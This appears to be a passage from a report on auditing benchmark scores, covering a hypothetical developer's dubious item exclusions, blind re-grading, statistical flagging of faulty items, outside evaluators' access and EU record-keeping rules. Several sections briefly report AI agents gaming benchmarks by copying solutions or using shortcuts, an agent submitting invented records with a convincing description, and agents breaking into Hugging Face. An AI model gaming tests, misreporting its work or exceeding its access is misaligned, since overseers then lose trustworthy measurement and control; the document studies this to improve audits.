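But this is not yet evidence that the developer did anything wrong. Every system fails an item that is truly impossible, so an accurate list of impossible items would also consist almost entirely of failures. Justified corrections can also change rankings substantially. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom to second from the top after other researchers revised the set.

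### Comparing exclusion times with the first grading

The auditor next compares the time of each exclusion with the time of the first grading. Suppose the grader finished scoring system A on 2 March, and all 40 exclusions have log dates between 4 and 6 March. Whoever excluded the items could have known which ones A had failed.

An exclusion made after grading can still be fair if it follows a rule the developer had already written down. The auditor therefore looks for a rule dated before grading. If there is none, the stated reasons for the exclusions matter more, and the auditor can test each reason by applying it to the items the developer kept.

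Suppose the developer logged 12 of the 40 items as broken because their instructions did not state the required output format. The auditor searches the 460 remaining items and finds 30 with the same omission. A passed 23 of them (77%), about its usual rate. Leaving out the format evidently doesn't make an item impossible, and the developer applied this reason to only some of the items that lacked the format. The 12 might still be unfair if their graders required an unusual format, so the auditor has to read them.

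The log may also record which items the reviewers opened. If they opened all 150 failures and only a few passes, most of the exclusions would be failures even if the reviewers judged each item carefully.

### Comparing exclusion rates across systems

Suppose the announcement compares A with two rivals, B and C, which the developer ran on the same 500 items. The developer removed the same 40 items for all three, so each has an exclusion rate of 8%. This avoids the plainly unfair comparison that would result from removing 40 items for A and only five for each rival, but the removals still affect the three scores differently.

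| System | Passes out of 500 | Passes among the 40 excluded items | Score on all 500 | Score on 460 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the developer's) | 350 | 2 | 70.0% | 75.7% | 5.7 points |
| B | 345 | 16 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 2.5 points |
| C | 330 | 13 | 66.0% | 68.9% | 2.9 points |

A's lead over B grows from 1.0 to 4.1 points. All three systems did worse on the excluded items than on the rest. This would happen if some of the items were broken, but it would also happen if the items were chosen from A's failures, because items that one system fails tend to be harder for other systems too.

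### Checking how rivals did on the excluded items

The 38 items that A failed need the closest examination. In the developer's own runs, B or C passed 20 of them under the original grading, so at least one system could solve each of those 20, unless the passes were false or the systems had help. If the auditor restores those 20 and accepts that the others are broken, A's score falls to 348 out of 480, or 72.5%.

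Comparing the excluded failures with those the developer kept shows whether the developer singled out broken items. A also failed 112 items that the developer kept. Suppose B or C passed 59 of these, or 53%, the same share as for the 38 excluded failures. If most of the excluded items had been broken, the rivals should have passed a much smaller share of them than of the kept ones. Judging by the rivals' results, the excluded items look like an ordinary selection of A's failures.

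The auditor still has to read the rivals' 20 passing answers. If a pass came from a weak test, a remembered solution or a lucky guess at an unstated name, the item may still be flawed.

The 18 items that neither rival passed need the same care, since they may only be difficult. The auditor can run newer or stronger systems on them, and each genuine pass shows that that item's label was wrong.

### Re-grading a blind sample

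The tests so far don't check whether the first verdicts were correct. To do that, the auditor has new graders mark a random sample of passes and failures. The graders shouldn't know which system produced an answer, what the first verdict was or whether the developer excluded the item. The government inspectors took the same precaution when they taped over hospitals' codes.

Suppose the auditor draws 70 of A's 350 passes and 50 of its 150 failures, then mixes them with the same number of runs from B and C. Two people independently mark each answer correct or wrong against written criteria, or declare the item broken. They settle any disagreements before they see the original verdicts.

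| A's first verdict | Runs sampled | Answer correct | Answer wrong | Item broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 70 | 63 | 7 | 0 |
| Fail | 50 | 5 | 40 | 5 |

A tenth of the sampled passes were false, which suggests about 35 false passes among all 350. A tenth of the sampled failures were correct answers and another tenth came from broken items, which suggests about 15 of each among all 150. The corrected score is therefore

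(350 − 35 + 15) / (500 − 15) = 330/485 = 68.0%.

With samples of this size, the 95% confidence interval is about 63% to 73%. It includes the original score of 70.0% but not the reported 75.7%, so the exclusions appear to have made the score less accurate.

An auditor who re-graded only the failures would have missed the 35 false passes. The corrected score would then have been 365 out of 485, or 75.3%, and the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the developer's figure was almost exactly right.

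The auditor can also use the sample to check the "broken" labels directly. Suppose 13 of the 50 sampled failures came from the developer's exclusion list. The developer had called all 13 broken, but the new graders, who didn't know this, called only two of them broken. Thirteen is a small number, so the auditor should have people check all 40 excluded items, again mixed with others so that they don't know which ones the developer removed.

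### Finding faulty items from response patterns

Statistics can provide another check on "broken" labels if many models have attempted the benchmark. Truong and colleagues start with a table with a row for each model, a column for each question, and a 1 for each correct answer or a 0 for each wrong one. They then look for questions whose pattern of right and wrong answers doesn't fit the rest.

The method starts from an assumption that people make whenever they report a single score, which is that the total captures everything the test shows about a model's ability. If so, the chance that a model passes a question depends only on the model's ability, θ, and the question's difficulty, z:

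chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)).

This is the Rasch model, which comes from research on educational and psychological tests. It assumes that a more able AI model has a better chance on every question. Models that pass one question should therefore tend to pass others and have higher totals. A negative correlation suggests that the question is faulty or the assumption is wrong.

Truong and colleagues use three statistics to look for such questions:

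- The item-total correlation measures whether models that pass a question also have higher total scores.
- The average tetrachoric correlation measures how closely results on the question follow results on each other question. It treats every pass or fail as the result of a hidden, continuous level of performance.
- The scalability coefficient measures whether a question's links with the others are stronger than chance would produce.

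Real questions vary widely on such measures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* correlated 66 models' results on each question in part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with their totals on the other questions. One question had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones well. Another had a correlation of −0.45, so models with higher totals were more likely to get it wrong.

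A grading fault can produce such a pattern. One GSM8K question asks for the total cost of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave its prices with two decimal places. Models that used the question's price format were marked wrong even when their arithmetic was correct.

Truong and colleagues tested the method on nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models on each. They ranked each benchmark's questions by average tetrachoric correlation, and reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious. The reviewers included two medical professionals for the medical tests and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed serious flaws in 42 of the 50 questions, a precision of 84%.

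When people inspected the first 100 questions of GSM8K, they found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading faults. Even questions picked at random from that benchmark would therefore be invalid about 30% of the time. The method does much better than that at its best, but a flag is still not enough reason to exclude a question without reading it.

Three systems are far too few for the invented audit. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. An auditor could get results for that many models from a public archive, if one covers the benchmark. OpenEval, one such archive, has results for 11 to 252 models, depending on the dataset.

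Suppose the auditor obtains results from 70 models and lists the 50 most suspicious of the 500 items. If the developer's 40 exclusions were unrelated to these statistics, about four of them would be on the list by chance. The auditor finds five, but many more should have appeared if most of the 40 had been faulty in ways that this method detects.

The method can't detect every fault. If all the models fail an item, their results have no variation to correlate, so the statistics can't separate an impossible item from a very hard one. This is a serious limit because "impossible" is the label auditors most need to check. The method also missed some faulty questions that only some models failed. Other researchers had already labelled 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and none of the three statistics flagged all of them.

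Sound items can be flagged too, particularly if a benchmark tests several skills, because results on a question about a less common skill may not follow the total score. The item-level data paper gives an example of how a single total can mislead. A set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal a character fears fell into three groups that largely matched the correct answer. Some of the difference between models seemed to come from a tendency to name certain animals, such as wolves.

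An AI model can do some of the reading. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions with their official answers and several models' responses. When o1 flagged a question as invalid, human reviewers agreed 98% of the time. But these are school maths problems, which are easy for leading models, so o1 may be less reliable on items it can't solve.

If the fault is in the grading, the evaluator usually doesn't need to exclude the item. They can accept both "$7" and "$7.00", for example, and regrade every model's stored answer to correct all the scores together.

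### What outside evaluators can see

An auditor can run these tests only with access to the records. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside organisations work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

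NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. These exceptions do not include evaluation logs, so METR can probably see them. But its task is to assess Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and it may have no reason to check how the company counted a coding score.

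Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI includes some evaluation records among the resources it lists for assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list, which contains "training and evaluation data", although each assessor receives only what its project needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes long extracts from the announcement that give the details for each organisation.

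| Assessor at OpenAI | Evaluation records it can see | What it will assess |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Recorded runs from training and evaluation, for one large training run | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed |
| Apollo Research | Relevant evaluation results, with training data and monitoring records | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | Alignment evaluations after the main training, with relevant results | The quality and coverage of those evaluations |
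| Goodfire | No evaluation records named, but access to models' internal workings | Training runs, debugging and alignment |

None of these projects audits published benchmark scores. Transluce's comes closest because it examines the tests themselves. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on how well OpenAI's evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. These are alignment tests, though, not the coding or science tests whose scores appear on a launch page. Access to evaluation results also may not include first verdicts, exclusion reasons or a log of changes, and the announcement doesn't mention these when it describes the four projects.

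Limits on interviews could also hinder a relabelling audit. If the only explanation in a log is "item broken", the auditor needs to ask the person who wrote it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the projects' narrow scope and said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

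Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. These restrictions would matter less with a detailed change log, since an auditor could confirm when an item was excluded and the stated reason without relying on an interview.

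Time is another constraint. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of OpenAI, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Three outside researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. A relabelling audit of one benchmark is much smaller. In the invented case, people would have to read 40 excluded items and re-grade 360 runs.

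Outsiders without such an agreement depend on what developers publish, but some of the tests require very little information. For example, if A's developer published only the names of the 40 excluded items, anyone with item-by-item results for rival systems could check which of those items the rivals had passed.

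## What an audit of records cannot settle

The hypothetical audit of system A gave good evidence that many of the developer's 40 exclusions were wrong and that the errors helped the developer, but no evidence that anyone meant to mislead customers.

### Error, bias and intent

| Finding | Evidence an auditor needs | Example for system A |
|---|---|---|
| A label was wrong | The item, the answers to it and the grading rules | B gave a correct answer to an "impossible" item |
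| Wrong labels favoured the developer | Every exclusion and changed verdict, with rivals' results | The exclusions added 5.7 points to A's score but only 2.5 and 2.9 to its rivals' |
| The developer meant to mislead | Messages, instructions or testimony | A manager told staff to find reasons to drop A's failures |

An auditor can confirm that a label is wrong by reading the item and the answer. To show that the errors favoured the developer, the auditor needs the whole history of changes, including any that lowered the developer's score, because a few errors in one direction can occur by chance. If ten wrong labels were each equally likely to help or hurt the developer, at least seven would help it about 17% of the time.

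Even a strong bias can have an innocent explanation. An engineer who investigates all of A's failures but few of its passes, and is too quick to blame the item, will produce a list much like the developer's. An employee whose manager has asked for a higher score will do the same. Both could log the same 40 exclusions with the same reason, "item broken", so an auditor couldn't tell from the log why either of them acted.

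The evidence that would distinguish these cases is usually outside the logs, such as an email in which a reviewer warned the company that the items were solvable before it published the score.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between effect and intent, but for AI agents rather than developers. They audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. For each suspicious run, they asked whether the benchmark allowed a shortcut, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. Each answer had to cite a stored record, such as the agent's actions, its submitted file or the grader's output.

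An agent that opened a hidden file but didn't use it did not count as having an inflated score. An agent can also get an inflated score without any strategy. The benchmark WildClawBench, for example, gave full credit to an empty submission.

### What the logs may leave out

So far we have assumed that the auditor has a complete and honest record. In practice the developer usually keeps the record, and even outside assessors who work inside the company depend on it. The table lists four gaps and ways to close them.

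| Gap | Remedy | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or deleted runs | An outsider starts, numbers and logs every run | Outside staff, slower testing and secure access to an unreleased model | The developer can still run trials elsewhere |
| Items dropped before the first recorded run | The developer commits to an item list in advance | The developer must explain every later repair | Earlier trials may have shaped the list |
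| Private test items | An auditor reads them in confidence, or an outsider writes and holds them | The auditor's time and a greater risk of leaks | Readers have to trust the auditor |
| Logs edited by the developer | An outsider holds copies or digital fingerprints of the log | Almost nothing for fingerprints, secure storage for full copies | Entries may have been false from the start |

Deleting whole runs can raise a score even if every remaining verdict is correct. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores on SWE-bench Verified vary from run to run with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer that ran the benchmark five times and kept only the best result would gain about 1.7 points on average. Gaps in the run numbers would reveal this only if the developer couldn't renumber the runs. Computing bills might also help, if they showed far more model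 use than the logged runs could explain.

Dropping items before the official list is fixed can have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer writes 600 tasks for its own benchmark and tries its system on them without keeping a log. The system passes 360, or 60%. The developer then drops 100 of the failures and announces a 500-item benchmark, on which the system scores 72%. The log of the official run contains every item on the official list, so the counts reconcile. Dropping items this way is harder with a public benchmark, because outsiders already have the original list.

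A developer can commit to a list of test items without revealing it by publishing a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one item produces a different code. An auditor who later receives the list can recompute the code and check that it matches. If the developer published the hash before training the system, it could not have chosen items based on that system's failures, although it could have used an older model's.

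Broken items will still turn up after a developer commits to a list of test items. The developer can exclude them, provided it publishes the original list, each change, and the score before and after.

Keeping test items private protects them from use in training, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether an excluded item was really impossible. An auditor who sees the items can check, at the risk of leaking them. Even when an outsider holds the items, testing a model through the developer's service sends the questions to the developer's computers.

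A developer can also send an outsider a new hash of the log every day, which lets the outsider detect any later edit to the old entries. But a false entry will pass this check if it was already in the log when the developer computed the hash.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows how a check that relies on self-reported information can fail. Its benchmark, ComtradeBench, requires an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The original grader examined the format of the submission and the agent's description of its work, but did not compare the records with the right answers. Correct records scored 0.987 out of 1, and so did invented records with a consistent description. An empty file with an orderly description scored 0.648. Correct records lost 0.398 when the description contradicted them.

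An auditor who checks only that a developer's log agrees with itself could make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem by regenerating the correct records and comparing the submissions with them. An auditor of system A could similarly rerun a random sample of items. Rerunning them takes computing time and requires access to the same version of the system. Because results vary between runs, a few mismatches wouldn't prove that the log was false.

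### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor re-grades 60 randomly chosen runs and finds no wrong verdicts. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 4.9%, so the sample can't rule out error rates up to about 4.9% at 95% confidence. For n runs with no wrong verdicts, this upper limit is roughly 3/n.

The limit is slightly lower when the sample is a large part of the whole. For a sample of 60 runs out of 500, it is 22 wrong verdicts, or 4.4%. If all 22 were false passes, the score would be 4.4 points too high. On the full set, A led B by 350 passes to 345, so six false passes would put A behind. To rule out six wrong verdicts among A's 500 runs, the auditor would have to check 196 runs and find no errors. Even then, errors in B's verdicts could change the order.

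These limits assume that reviewers notice every wrong verdict they see. If they notice only three in four, the error rate in a large set could be as high as about 6.5% even when they find no errors in a sample of 60.

Sampling is a poor way to test a close ranking, but a small sample can rule out large errors. If 20% of verdicts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 60 runs would be less than one in 500,000.

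### When auditors make mistakes

*Auditing the Audit* is about a different kind of audit, one that edits benchmark questions to see whether scores change when they should. Li and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on 200 items from each of five safety benchmarks, which made ten model-benchmark pairs. They changed the format of each question, its wording, or the feature that the benchmark was meant to test. A good benchmark should usually respond more to the last kind of change. The researchers found five kinds of failure in their own work:

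- Some edits had no effect on the test. The program changed the labels on answer options, but the scoring code ignored the new labels, so the model appeared unaffected by a change it never received.
- The program for extracting answers couldn't read most of one model's replies.
- Some scoring didn't follow the benchmark's method. Mistral's 99% on CrowS-Pairs looked like excellent fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotyped sentence.
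- The margin of error was unreliable because the calculation treated each question and its edited version as unrelated.
- The audit's main measure didn't suit every benchmark. On BBQ, a fair model should give the same answer when a question names a different social group, but the measure gave a fair model and a broken benchmark the same low result.

The researchers introduced one of the scoring faults while fixing another problem, and noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers. After the repairs, the verdict changed for seven of the ten pairs.

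Li and colleagues then applied six checks to decide how far to trust each result.

| Status | Pairs | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 3 | The edits missed what the grader read, or the measure didn't suit the benchmark |
| Grader not validated | 3 | Nobody had compared the grader's verdicts with human labels |
| Failed a numerical check | 2 | The model's score was too close to guessing |
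| Exploratory | 2 | The result passed the working checks, but two checks were not yet in place |
| Confirmatory | 0 | This status required all six checks |

No pair reached confirmatory status, but none could have, because two of the six checks were only proposals. The result therefore doesn't mean that all five benchmarks are bad. It also comes from a single case study, so it can't show how often other audits fail in these ways.

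The researchers planned to test a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, but dropped it after the first runs and before the repaired ones, and they disclosed that this was their own decision. Auditors' exclusions can therefore raise the same doubts as developers' exclusions. Li and colleagues recommend that every audit publish a history of its bugs, including how the auditors found each one, what it would have led readers to wrongly believe, and how much the repair changed the result.

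Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction in advance and confirmed it with the grader they had chosen, but the effect disappeared when they scored the same runs against the correct answers. Registering a plan stops researchers from changing it to suit the results, but it doesn't make the grader accurate.

Using an AI judge doesn't remove these problems. Shao and colleagues compared theirs with human labels on 53 runs from a science benchmark. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which an agent had copied a published solution, and it wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. On another benchmark it matched all 21 human labels, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of 13%.

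Human and AI reviewers can also disagree about whether an item is broken. The two reviews in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro must have disagreed on at least 49 tasks. An auditor can show how much such disagreements matter by reporting a range of scores. Suppose reviewers agree that ten of A's failed items are broken but disagree about another 20. A scores 71.4% if the auditor drops only the ten and 74.5% if the auditor drops all 30. Reporting only one of these scores would hide a difference three times as large as A's original lead over B.

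### What EU rules require developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep some records of evaluations. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. That chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", such as helping someone carry out a large cyberattack.

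The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires developers to give the Commission's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks. They must describe the tasks and how they ran and scored the tests. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

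Developers must keep a detailed description of the evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and track key decisions in their risk assessments. According to the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per luso dellIA per finalita generali* (2025), the safety chapter's record-keeping measure covers the extra documentation that the Act requires for these models.

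None of these duties explicitly requires a list of excluded items or changed verdicts. A full description of the scoring ought to include them, and dropping 40 items could count as a key decision, but a developer might describe the scoring only in general terms. Five random samples are unlikely to reveal what such a description omits. If the developer of system A drew them from all 500 runs, they would include an excluded item only about a third of the time, and they could not include one if it drew them from the 460 counted runs.

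The code also requires developers to give evaluation teams enough resources to find and fix bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. This encourages one-sided review, but for a sensible reason, since underestimating a dangerous ability is usually more harmful than overestimating it. The code also requires results to be as accurate as possible, and its examples of good practice include blind labelling and reporting how often reviewers agree.

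A low score can benefit a developer under the code. If a new model scores no higher than an accepted safe model on relevant benchmarks, and meets other conditions, the developer does not have to arrange independent outside evaluations of it. Removing items the new model passed could help it qualify, so an auditor of these scores should look for exclusions that lower them.

The coding and science scores on a launch page fall under these duties only if they bear on a systemic risk. The AI Office has had the power to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, sent later that month, covered independent outside evaluations among other subjects. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers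 of systemic-risk models received extra questions.

Developers can face fines for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which makes it riskier to hand over an edited log. Under an EU regulation, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. It could use that access to rerun excluded items without relying on the developer's record.

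Insiders may also give the AI Office evidence about intent. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets engineers, contractors and compliance staff report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. An engineer who was told to drop A's failures could supply the message containing that instruction, which the evaluation log lacks. The separate complaints tool for the public isn't anonymous and doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.
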